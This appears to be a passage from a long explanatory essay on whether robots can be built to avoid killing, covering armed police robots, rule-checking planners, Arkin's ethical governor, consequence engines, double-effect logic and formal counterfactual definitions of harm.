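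Whether such a robot would save lives depends largely on whether it would replace shootings. The Policing Project, which proposes rules for US policing, reports opponents' fear that armed robots would lead police to use force more often, partly because a suspect on a screen seems less like a person. Suppose robots prevented ten police shootings a year that would have killed five people. With a 0.1% chance of death per use, police could use the robots 5,000 times a year before they killed as many people as they saved. The robots would save lives if officers used them only in place of guns, but if officers also used them on everyone who was slow to obey, the gain could easily vanish and many more people would be hurt.

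The two sides also judge the injury against different baselines. The military's measure uses the person's condition before the weapon hit them, so a broken rib counts as harm. Supporters of police robots use what would have happened if an officer had shot the person, so they see the broken rib as the better outcome. This second comparison is fair only if an officer would otherwise have fired.

The Policing Project proposes a moratorium on lethal and less-lethal force by police robots. It argues that police face too little oversight and liability for wrongdoing, and that researchers know too little about how armed robots affect people. A task force could study the question and recommend safeguards before the moratorium ended. The complaint about oversight also applies to an officer's Taser, so by itself it doesn't justify a special rule for robots. The lack of research is a better reason for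 one, because the case for armed robots depends on how often they would replace guns, and nobody has shown that they would.

A moratorium would also preserve many of the benefits of distance, because unarmed robots provide distance too. *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home* (Bindman) reports that in June 2026, sheriff's deputies in Sacramento County used a magnet on a drone to pull a knife from the hand of an apparently unconscious man. But unarmed robots don't always prevent a shooting. In 2025, US police killed at least 24 people after sending in drones or robots, often to find somebody who had barricaded themselves in a building. That figure leaves out everyone who came out alive, so it doesn't show that the robots made things worse.

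School shootings are the hardest case for the moratorium, because an attacker can kill many people before police arrive. If a drone could reliably stop an attacker in 60 seconds, forbidding it would lead to deaths that it could have prevented. But EFF objects that the company's demonstrations use stationary mannequins in controlled conditions, and that a gunman shooting at a drone might hit pupils fleeing behind it. As of May 2026, nobody had used the drones against a real attacker.

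## Can a robot check a ban on killing before it acts?

The pilots of the school drones decide when to use force. A robot without a pilot would have to check its own plans. Researchers have designed several programs that compare a proposed action with a rule before the robot acts. The order to hold the kitchen door shut during a fire is a good test of these programs.

### A list of conditions to leave alone

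The planner that Weld and Etzioni described in 1994 has no general definition of harm. Its designers instead list conditions that it must not disturb. If W₀ is the state of the world when the order arrives and W_j is the state after the robot's j-th action, a plan obeys the constraint "don't disturb C" when, for every j,

if C is true in W₀, then C is true in W_j

The robot must never make C false, even briefly, but it has no duty to make C true. Two constraints can therefore never contradict each other. If one protects an open door and another protects a shut door, the robot obeys both by leaving the door as it found it.

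For the kitchen, a designer might protect the condition "the kitchen is empty or the door can open". Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint and works out when the effect would break it. Leaning on the door stops it from opening, which breaks the constraint if the kitchen is occupied. The planner then has four options:

- *Disavow* the conflict, if the door was already jammed and leaning on it changes nothing.
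- *Confront* it, by removing whatever makes the action harmful. If the door stays shut only when the robot pushes hard, the robot can plan to push gently.
- *Evade* it, by getting the person out first.
- *Refuse* the action and look for another plan.

Weld and Etzioni's disk-clearing program can avoid a conflict with a constraint by copying a file to tape before deleting it. Checking an action's effects against a constraint is quick, because the work grows only with the number of effects and the length of the constraint.

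The constraint is weak because it only forbids making things worse than they were when the order arrived. The robot is therefore allowed to lean on the jammed door even if somebody is trapped behind it. Weld and Etzioni considered a version that would also make the robot prevent other people's mistakes. They expected users to find it extremely annoying, and they worried that the robot might spend all its time looking for dangers and never do any work.

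They also defined a weaker constraint, "restore C", which lets the robot make C false as long as C is true again at the end. This works for keeping drawers closed, but it would be dangerous for breathing, because the robot could cover a baby's mouth while working and uncover it when finished. Direct orders override the constraint. If an order leaves something unrestored, the damaged state becomes the starting point for the next order, and the robot never has to repair it.

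All the ethical content of this design is in the list. If the designer forgot about kitchen doors, the robot would pass its own check even while trapping somebody. The broader condition "everyone is alive" would cover every way of dying, but the planner would have to predict that a shut door leads to death from smoke. It cannot, because it is built on the assumption that only its own actions change the world. Weld and Etzioni analysed examples and running times but reported no trials.

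### Arkin's ethical governor

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, credit Arkin with introducing the ethical governor to autonomous systems. He named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. His governor sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapons that would carry it out. Its inputs are the proposed attack, the sensors' classification of the target, outside intelligence and two lists of rules. The *prohibitions* come from the laws of war and the mission's rules. The *obligations* specify what the robot has to attack and also come from the mission's rules.

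The check begins only once a human has authorised lethal force and somebody has accepted responsibility for it. It then has four steps:

1. The sensors must have identified the target with enough confidence. The threshold can differ from mission to mission.
2. No prohibition may apply. One of them, for example, applies when the target is close to a cultural landmark.
3. At least one obligation must apply. If the robot has no duty to fire, it may not fire.
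4. The governor takes the most effective weapon and looks for the release point that would destroy the target with the least other damage, skipping any point that breaks a prohibition. If the damage is still too great for the importance of the target, it tries the next weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, it suppresses the attack.

A table sets the limit on collateral damage. It rates targets from 1 to 5 by importance, allowing no collateral damage for the least important and a high level for the most important. Arkin's team invented these values for the demonstration.

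In one simulated mission, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its permitted attack zone. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor suppressed the attack. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejected a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would have damaged the hospital. It then found another release point that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

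The taxi shows that the governor does not look for the least deadly attack overall. The drone also carried smaller missiles, which the team assumed would endanger civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. The governor never tried them, because it stops at the first weapon whose damage is acceptable. (The team also assumed that a missile had only a 20% chance of destroying the convoy, against 90% for the bomb, so a commander might have chosen the bomb anyway.)

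These demonstrations ran only in software. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) also classed Arkin's work as simulation, and they knew of only two projects, including their own, that had given real robots even limited moral principles.

### Deleting the permission to kill

An engineer could easily turn Arkin's governor into a ban on killing by emptying its list of obligations. Step 3 would then always fail, and the governor would suppress every lethal act. The cemetery rule, the table of acceptable damage and the search for a release point would have no effect, and the robot wouldn't have to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

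An engineer should not rely on an empty list alone, because the next mission's rules could restore the permission to kill. Arkin's design stores those rules, including the obligations, in a short-term memory that changes with each operation. It stores the laws of war in a long-term memory that nobody can alter without a special two-key permission. Adding a prohibition on all lethal attacks to the long-term memory would be safer.

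The larger difficulty is that the governor examines only acts already labelled as lethal. Labelling is easy for a drone, because releasing a bomb is obviously lethal. A household robot's order to hold a door shut has no such label, so it would go to the motors unchecked. The governor would need another program to recognise which ordinary acts could kill, and that program would have to make most of the difficult predictions. It would also need a cut-off for acts that kill only occasionally, such as firing a stun gun.

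### Simulating the consequences

A robot that predicts what will happen doesn't need such a label. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe one with a "consequence engine", a simulator that tries out each available action and scores the danger to everyone nearby. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a slow collision and 10 means a probably fatal fall. In their example, a human is walking towards a hole and the robot has four choices:

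| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Go ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses whatever is least dangerous for the human. Here it goes right and bumps into the human, who then doesn't reach the hole.

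Winfield and colleagues built something closer to Asimov's duty to protect people than to his ban on harming them. A robot that only had to avoid killing could turn left and drive past the human, who would be no worse off than if the robot had stood still and let them fall. A strict ban on injuring people might even forbid the bump that saves the human's life.

The test of this idea used small wheeled robots, with one playing the human and another the rescuer. The "human" swerved to avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. A tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and twice a second a laptop simulated the next ten seconds for about 30 possible moves. When the simulator predicted a fall, the rescuer drove towards the "human" to make it swerve.

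With one stand-in human, the rescuer succeeded in every run, though Winfield and colleagues do not give the number of runs. When two headed for the hole at once, it saved at least one in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. In the other 14 runs it saved neither. *On internal models, part 2* (Winfield, 2014) describes one of these failures as "really great dithering". Asimov's robot on Mercury ran in circles for much the same reason. When the rescuer saved somebody, it was often because one stand-in happened to start slightly earlier or in a slightly different place.

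Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a rule for deciding whom to save, because they thought the choice should rest on ethical grounds and not on engineering convenience. That is a fair reason to consult an ethicist, but choosing at random would probably have saved more of the stand-ins than hesitating did.

This design gets its ethical content from the danger scores and the simulator. The designers don't have to list every harmful action, but the simulator has to include every process that could hurt someone. A simulator that modelled only movement would show the person in the kitchen standing safely behind a door. The experiments also made prediction fairly easy. The engineers had programmed the hole into the simulator, and the rescuer predicted that the others would keep moving in a straight line. A real person might stop, or push past the robot into the hole.

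*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a later version for humanoid Nao robots, which samples a limited set of options instead of scoring a whole grid of positions. It still scores each option by measures such as how close it brings a human to danger. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield argues that consequences are convenient because a robot can estimate them, and that it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties. This seems too pessimistic about bans, because Weld and Etzioni's planner and Arkin's governor both contain prohibitions that no benefit can outweigh. The difficulty is recognising when those prohibitions apply.

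### What a proof can establish

A few successful trials don't show that a robot will always follow its rule. Dennis and colleagues therefore rebuilt the consequence engine to examine it with a *model checker*, a program that explores every possible run of another program and tests whether a statement is true in all of them. They replaced the arena with a grid of 25 squares, put the hole in the middle and gave each of two humans a 50% chance of moving towards it at every step.

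They proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. One human never fell, but the other fell with about 72% probability. The robot's first move took it to a far corner before it could tell that anybody was in danger.

Dennis and colleagues then tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four imaginary actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 cases. They proved that the engine never chose an action it predicted would put a human in the hole unless it predicted the same of every other action.

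This proof covers how the engine ranks its predictions, but not whether the predictions are true. If the simulator leaves out smoke, the engine can rank holding the kitchen door shut as safe, and the proof is still valid. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the simulator. They add that the engine considers only one action at a time, so the robot could move into a position where every next action harms somebody.

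Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks whether a machine follows its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether the specification is right. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) discusses the work of Dennis and colleagues alongside an "ethical Turing test", in which researchers compare a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. Such a test could catch a robot that traps people in fires. It would be less useful for judging a robot's choice of whom to save, because ethicists disagree. The paper's own approach uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. This suits a claim like "the person is in danger" better than a strict choice between true and false, but someone still has to decide how much danger is acceptable.

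### Checking what the robot intends

The rebuilt engine adds up the danger to all the humans, so it would kill one person to save two if it predicted no better result. The *doctrine of double effect*, a long-studied principle in ethics, allows some of these killings and forbids others, depending partly on intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, translated it into a formal logic that a theorem prover can use. An action has to meet five conditions:

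1. No rule forbids the action itself.
2. The good effects outweigh the bad by more than a chosen margin.
3. The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would prefer a situation in which it did not have to act.

They left the fifth condition out of the program because it requires difficult reasoning about how the agent would behave if things were different.

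The program checks the second condition by adding up the value of the states the action brings about, subtracting the value of those it ends, and comparing the result with the margin. It checks the fourth by deleting every statement about the people and objects involved in the bad effect. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect was a means to it.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the program on two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In the first version, the agent can switch it to another track, where it will kill a third person. In the second, the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley to stop it. Each death counts as −1, so saving two people and killing one gives a net benefit of 1, which exceeds the required margin of 0.5 in both versions. If the program deletes the third person, switching the trolley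 still saves the two people, but in the second version nothing stops the trolley. The program therefore allows the switch and forbids the push. Each step of the calculation took about a second or less.

This is a limited permission to kill rather than a ban. Suppose two children are in the hall outside the burning kitchen, and a robot holds the door shut to keep the smoke from them. The person inside dies. The robot passes because saving two lives outweighs losing one, it intends only to protect the children, and the door would hold back the smoke even if the kitchen were empty. A designer could prevent this by listing killing as a forbidden action under the first condition, but the program would then need a definition of killing that covers holding a door shut.

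The robot's good intention is also less of a discovery than it seems, because Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote in an obligation to save the two people on the track. In their logic, an agent who believes it has an obligation intends to fulfil it. They say they would ideally derive the obligation from more basic premises.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord have a good reason for treating intention separately from behaviour. Suppose two driverless cars each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car satisfies the doctrine of double effect, although both cars move identically. An outside observer could not tell them apart, so the check requires access to the system's intentions, which a safety filter does not need. They accept that a complete black box therefore cannot be verified. Asking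 the system what it intends would help only if it answered honestly.

An action can also pass the program's checks because the programmers forgot a rule or failed to record an intention. The program treats the first condition as met if it cannot prove that a rule forbids the action, and the ban on bad intentions as met if it cannot prove that the agent has a bad intention. For a ban on killing, it would be safer to require proof that the action is permitted, though a robot held to that standard might do very little.

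*Strength Factors* (2017) extends the logic with a system for reasoning about uncertainty, which the original program lacked. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, report that researchers have used the same logic to model several versions of double effect, virtue ethics and weakness of will. They also sketch an algorithm to help automate its proofs. Speed could still be a problem in a real robot, because no program can settle every question in a logic this expressive. The robot would need a rule for what to do when time runs out, and refusing to act would be a bad choice if it were already leaning on the door.

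### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

Each of these programs depends on people having put some moral judgement into it beforehand. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that this cannot succeed in general. According to *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post about their paper, they reason that a machine could exercise moral judgement only if somebody could reduce that judgement to a complete set of principles. They hold that nobody can do this, so an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement. They draw on the philosopher John McDowell, who held that however carefully someone wrote a moral code, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases.

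According to the blog post, a machine may not need such a code, because engineers can train a program on many examples and let it find its own patterns without stating any principles. This argument has become stronger since 2015, now that robots such as those in *AutoRT* use language models to assess their tasks. But a trained model lacks much of what made the earlier designs attractive. Dennis and colleagues could prove something about their engine because its rule was short and explicit, whereas a trained model is close to the black box that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord could not verify.

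Another reply, which Arkin has made, is that a machine without moral judgement might still make fewer mistakes than a soldier. Purves and colleagues partly accept this, but they answer that people who fight in a war must act for the right moral reasons, and a machine does not do so just by producing the right result.

A supporter of a ban on killing can answer more simply that a ban needs much less judgement than a permission to kill. The robot can skip the law of war's questions about combatants, surrender and proportionality. It needs to determine whether a person is present and whether its action would kill them, which are mainly questions of fact. McDowell's difficult cases still arise. The robot might refuse to stop a gunman in a hospital, for example. But its designers know in advance that its moral mistakes will mostly be refusals, and can arrange for a human to take over.

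This answer works well for weapons. Purves and colleagues object to machines that decide whom to kill, and their objection mostly doesn't apply to a robot that never makes that decision.

But a robot can get even the factual questions wrong. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* recalls a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed Asimov's First Law because it could avoid people. The robot was only avoiding sources of heat, so it could not have told a person from the fire in a burning kitchen.

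The answer is also weaker in cases that don't involve weapons, where it is harder to tell what counts as killing. Suppose a nursing robot could stop a dying patient's severe pain with a dose of morphine that may shorten the patient's life by a day. Many doctors would give it. A robot banned from killing could do the same only if its designers had already decided that this is not killing. They would have to make similar decisions about switching off a ventilator or holding a door against smoke. They could avoid some of these decisions by banning only weapons and violent blows, but that ban would not protect the person in the kitchen.

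## When has the machine done the harm?

A robot designed to avoid doing harm needs a definition of harm, and the designers of the programs that check its plans have to supply one. A court also needs a definition when a manufacturer denies that its robot hurt anyone in an accident. Philosophers have argued about the definition for decades, mostly without robots in mind, and in 2022 two groups of computer scientists expressed rival definitions mathematically. Here, a person is "worse off" if they are injured, ill or dead. What their condition is compared with changes from case to case, because much of the disagreement is about which comparison to use.

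### Better off without it

The most widely accepted definition of harm is the *counterfactual comparative account*, according to which an act harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. A robot arm that breaks a man's wrist harms him if he would otherwise have gone home uninjured. A surgical robot does not harm a woman on balance when it cuts her open to remove a tumour that would have killed her.

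Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. They replace "without it" with a specific *default action*, such as giving a patient no treatment. Suppose the robot takes action a and the person ends up in condition y. Let y* be a condition the person might have ended up in under the default action, and let U measure how well off somebody is in each condition. The harm is then

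h = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}

The sum runs over every possible outcome y*. P(y* | a, y) is the probability that the default action would have led to y*, given what actually happened. The second part is how much better off the person would have been under y*, or zero if they would have been no better off.

For example, let U run from 0 for dead to 1 for healthy, and suppose a robot injures somebody, leaving them at 0.7. If the robot had taken the default action, the person would have had a 90% chance of staying healthy and a 10% chance of dying. The harm is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. Richens and colleagues define benefit in the same way with the subtraction reversed, which gives 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.07. Before acting, a robot can average h over the outcomes it predicts.

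### Two treatments that save the same number

Richens and colleagues apply the formula to a disease that kills half of its untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80 of every 100 patients survive.

If treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered and patients who would not, 100 patients divide up like this:

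| | 50 who would have recovered untreated | 50 who would have died untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50 live | 30 live, 20 die |
| Treatment 2 | 40 live, 10 die | 40 live, 10 die |

Treatment 1 kills nobody who would have lived, so its expected harm is zero. Treatment 2 kills ten people in every 100 who would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. But it also saves ten more of the patients who would have died than Treatment 1 does, so the same number survive under either treatment.

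According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1. A patient might be indifferent, which seems reasonable because she doesn't know which column she is in and has an 80% chance of surviving either way. The argument for treatment 1 is that killing a patient is worse than failing to cure one, which is also the idea behind a ban on killing. Here doctors can act on that idea without losing more patients, because both treatments save equally many people.

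### Paying to avoid harm

To build this preference into a machine, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm from the person's wellbeing:

V = U − λh

The number λ is the agent's *harm aversion*. The agent is indifferent between the two treatments when λ is zero, but chooses treatment 1 for any positive λ, because treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ.

A larger λ can lead to more deaths. Suppose researchers improve treatment 2 so that it cures 90% of patients and kills 10%, half of whom would have recovered untreated. It now scores 0.9 − 0.05λ, which beats treatment 1 only if λ is less than 2. A medical robot with a λ of 3 would stay with treatment 1. In every 100 patients, it would let ten more die to avoid killing five who would have recovered untreated. A ban on killing is the extreme case, in which λ is infinite and no number of cures could justify the improved treatment.

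The gains from a moderate λ can be large, though. Richens and colleagues tested the idea on a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, fitted to data from clinical trials. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day. A somewhat lower dose would reduce the expected harm by 90% and lose only 2% of the effect. Those figures depend on the model's assumptions about how one patient would respond to different doses. Researchers can't observe those responses directly in a trial.

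Harm aversion also differs from caution. In another of their examples, Alice invests $80 and expects $100 back, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximises her average return multiplies the investment by 20, which could turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. One that also penalises variation in the return never makes the clever trade, and if the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment. It penalises the market's swings even though it didn't cause them. A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone, so if it is averse enough, it makes the trade that adds $10.

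A care robot that only minimised accidents could make the same mistake as the cautious assistant and keep an old man in his chair all day because walking is dangerous. A harm-averse robot would count his lost freedom as a harm if the default action were to let him walk and its designers had included freedom in U.

### Why records of outcomes are not enough

Most machine-learning systems learn from records of what somebody did and what happened next. Richens and colleagues call an objective *factual* if an agent can score it from such records alone, as it can with survival rates or ratings from human trainers. Harm is not factual in this sense, because it depends on what would have happened to the same person under a different action, and nobody ever observes both outcomes.

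An agent with a factual objective can provably do needless harm if its surroundings change in certain ways. An action is needlessly harmful here if some other action would leave people at least as well off on average while doing less harm. The proof covers any factual objective, on the mild assumption that people care about outcomes and not only about which action the agent chooses.

The two treatments show why. Suppose trainers teach a medical robot to avoid treatment 2 by adding a penalty to every death that follows it. Then a supplier mixes up the labels, so that the bottle marked "1" now contains the drug that kills. Each bottle still saves 80 patients in 100, and the robot's records look the same as before. It goes on choosing bottle 1, however often it retrains. Any other score based on those records would also rank the bottles the same way before and after the mix-up, so in one of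 the two situations it must rank the harmful bottle at least as high as the harmless one. (A robot that always took the default action would escape the problem, because the default does no harm by definition, but it would never treat anyone.)

The theorem shows that such a change is possible, not that it is likely. A penalty for harm doesn't solve the problem by itself. After the mix-up, a harm-averse robot chooses correctly only if it knows which drug kills, and it can't learn that from survival records either. It would need other evidence, such as post-mortem examinations or an understanding of how the drugs work. Richens and colleagues mostly assume that the agent already has a correct causal model, which is a strong assumption for a home robot.

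### What can an observer infer?

Records of outcomes do put limits on the harm. With either treatment, 20 patients in 100 die. Perhaps all 20 would have recovered untreated, or perhaps none would, so the harm lies somewhere between 0 and 20%. In general, if a fraction p₀ of people do well under the default action and a fraction p do well under the action the agent takes, the harm lies between

max{0, p₀ − p} and min{p₀, 1 − p}

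Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, use limits of this kind to study how much harm an AI agent believes it is doing. They assume that each outcome is either good or bad, and that the agent's predictions about the effects of its decisions match what observers see. An observer can then calculate a range for the harm the agent believes it causes, but not the exact figure. For example, two medical robots that both give treatment 2 might have identical behaviour and records, even though one believes the treatment kills only patients who would have died anyway and the other believes it kills only patients who would have recovered.

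The formula printed in the paper seems to contain a mistake. Its range, from max{0, p₀ + p − 1} to min{p₀, p}, is correct for the chance that a person would do well under *both* actions. If everyone were perfectly safe whatever the agent did, the printed formula would put the harm at 100%. For the two treatments it gives 30% to 50%, although the harms are 0% and 10%. The corrected limits still support the paper's main conclusion about harm, that an agent's behaviour narrows down its beliefs without fully determining them.

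How closely accident records can pin down the harm a robot causes depends on how safe the default is. Suppose 99% of people stay unhurt when a household robot stands idle, and 90% stay unhurt when it does a certain job. The share of people who are hurt but would have been unhurt had the robot stood idle must be between 9% and 10%, so ordinary accident records are almost enough. The records narrow the range much less in a burning house, where many people would have died whatever the robot did. If the robot is wrong about the effects of its actions, its beliefs about the harm may also fall outside the range. Bellot and colleagues show that observers can allow for small errors like this by widening the range.

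### Harm as causing something bad

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from the idea that to harm somebody is to cause them to end up badly. They use a *default utility*, which is a level of wellbeing, where Richens and colleagues use a default action. On their definition, an act harms a person if

1. the person ends up below the default utility, and
2. the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

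The harm is *strict* if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have turned out even worse.

One test for causation is more flexible than asking what would have happened otherwise. We imagine a different act, and we may hold some other facts fixed as they actually were. If the person then ends up better off, the actual act was a cause of the bad outcome. The test is *contrastive* because it compares two acts and their outcomes.

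### The crate that would have fallen anyway

Suppose a warehouse robot is holding a crate above a worker by a worn strap. The robot lets go, and the crate kills him. If the robot had held on, the strap would have snapped a second later and the crate would have killed him anyway. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*, because one cause produces the effect before another cause can.

If the default action is to keep hold, the worker would still have died, so U(y*) and U(y) are both zero and the basic formula gives no harm. Hardly anyone would accept that result, or the harm of one second that the formula would give if U measured length of life.

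Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a second version of the formula, which follows only selected chains of cause and effect. Letting go killed the worker and also stopped the strap from snapping. To leave out the effect on the strap, we imagine that the robot keeps hold and the strap does not snap. The worker then lives, so the harm is 1.

Beckers and colleagues reach the same verdict. The strap did not snap, so they can hold that fact fixed while imagining that the robot holds on. In that case the worker survives, so letting go was a cause of his death. If the default utility is the utility of being alive, the robot harmed him. The harm is also strict, since holding on would have been no worse for him.

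They object that Richens and colleagues don't explain how to select the chains, so people can choose whichever ones give the answer they want. The complaint is fair, but Richens and colleagues have a reason for leaving the choice open. Suppose a thief steals one of a man's two dollars, which prevents a better thief from stealing both. Now suppose a woman shoots a prisoner because it is the only way to spare him from being tortured to death. Both acts prevent something worse, and the two cases have the same causal structure. Yet most people would say that the thief harmed the man, and many would say that the woman did not harm the prisoner. Richens and colleagues therefore count only the direct effect in the robbery and the total effect in the shooting.

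A robot that plans ahead and counts only total effects could drop the crate whenever it predicted that the strap was about to snap, and a wrong prediction would kill someone. Counting only direct effects would prevent it from ever shoving a worker out of the way of a falling crate, because the shove hurts and the crate is a separate threat.

Beckers and colleagues deal with the shove by distinguishing harm from strict harm. In their example, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead. The human driver would need ten seconds to take over, but the crash is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, injuring the driver much less severely than doing nothing would have. By their definition, the car harmed the driver but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

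The driver replies that he could have swerved round the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and if alerting him counts as one of the car's options, then steering into the fence was a strict harm after all. The verdict depends on which options are considered, and in this example the manufacturer chose them.

Holding facts fixed can also give the wrong answer. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier who is drowning while an officer stands on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays there, and the second sniper kills the soldier. Under the definition, we can hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not shoot. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever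 the officer did.

This is a good counterexample, but it is uncomfortably similar to the crate case, since in both the choice determines only which of two threats kills the victim. We blame the robot and not the officer mainly because the robot dropped the crate itself, whereas somebody else shot the soldier. A definition for robots would probably have to state that difference.

### The man nobody caught

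Suppose an old man slips on the stairs and breaks his hip, and a robot standing next to him does not catch him. If the default action is to leave him alone, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm, however easily the robot could have caught him, because the robot took the default action. If the default is to catch him, the harm is the whole difference between a broken hip and an unbroken one.

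Beckers and colleagues also need a default to settle the case. They allow omissions to be causes, so the robot's failure to catch the man did cause his broken hip. But it harmed him only if he ended up below the default utility. He did if the default is the condition of a man who gets downstairs safely, but not if it is the condition of a man who falls with nobody there to help.

They see this flexibility as an advantage and illustrate it with tipping. A waiter in the United States relies on tips, so a customer who leaves none arguably harms him. In much of Europe a waiter doesn't expect a tip, so the same customer merely fails to benefit him. Similarly, a robot that a care home bought to steady its residents on the stairs harms the old man if it fails to catch him, but a robot delivering a parcel does not. Hutler and colleagues make the same distinction with their "sphere of responsibility".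 The delivery robot's designers may still deserve criticism, because whether a machine ought to stand by is a separate moral question from whether it does harm by standing by.

### Who should choose the default?

In the burning kitchen, the choice of default can decide whether the robot has done harm. If the default is to stand idle, a robot that holds the door shut kills the person inside. But if the default is the building's fire procedure, which requires everyone to keep doors shut, the robot's harm is zero because it did what the default required.

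Beckers and colleagues make a similar objection to default actions. A doctor prescribes the standard medicine, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, though by accident. But if the default is to follow clinical guidelines, the formula gives zero harm, because it never counts a default action as harmful.

Richens and colleagues would change the default to suit the question. They compare the medicine with no treatment to find out what it did to the patient, and compare a doctor's decision not to treat with the guidelines to find out whether it was negligent. This answers the objection, but it also means that nobody can say whether the robot did harm without specifying the comparison. Richens and colleagues accept this and offer no general method for choosing the default action. Beckers and colleagues offer none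 for the default utility either, and say that reasonable people can disagree about it.

Philosophers can leave the question open, but an engineer has to choose a default for the software. Manufacturers should not choose it alone, because a court might later judge them by it. No one should choose it after an accident either, because by then it is obvious which side each default favours.

A regulator could require two comparisons, one with a robot that does nothing and one with a robot that does its assigned job competently. The robot would have done harm if it left somebody worse off than either of those robots would have. The allergic patient is worse off than with no treatment. The patient whose surgical robot left a sponge inside is worse off than after a competent operation, so it no longer matters when we imagine the robot going idle. The delivery robot has not done harm under this test,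 because catching people is not its job. A robot that holds the kitchen door shut has done harm, at least if the person inside would otherwise have got out.

This proposal would cause problems for rescuers. Beckers and colleagues discuss a rescuer who accidentally breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out of a fast river. If no gentler rescue was possible, the rescuer did not harm her. If one was possible, the answer depends on whether the default outcome is that she is saved with her arm unbroken or that she drowns. The designers of a rescue robot would have to decide beforehand how much force a competent rescue requires. If they set the limit low enough to avoid any risk of breaking her arm, the robot might lose its grip and let her drown.

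### A rule for keeping your distance

Neither definition is easy to use while a machine is moving. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether harm occurred is computationally intractable in general, although they expect real cases to involve only a few variables. Driverless-car engineers have taken a more practical approach. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, defines in advance how a car must behave to avoid causing a crash.

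One of its rules sets the minimum distance to the car in front. Suppose that car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at a rate b_max. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, and in the worst case it is still speeding up during that time, at a rate a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min. If the rear car starts at speed v_r and the front car at v_f, the rear car needs a gap of

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

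or no gap if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), one behind the other. When the front car brakes, the rear car takes 1 second to respond and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during that second. The rear car then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8. The rear car covers 21 metres before it brakes and another 60.5 while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the minimum gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25, or 56.5 metres.

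The rule needs no estimate of what would have happened to anyone. The car's controller can check the distance many times a second, and a court can check it again from the car's records. But somebody has to choose the constants, and they matter as much as the default did. If the rear car has to brake at 8 metres per second squared instead of 4, the minimum gap falls from 56.5 metres to about 26.

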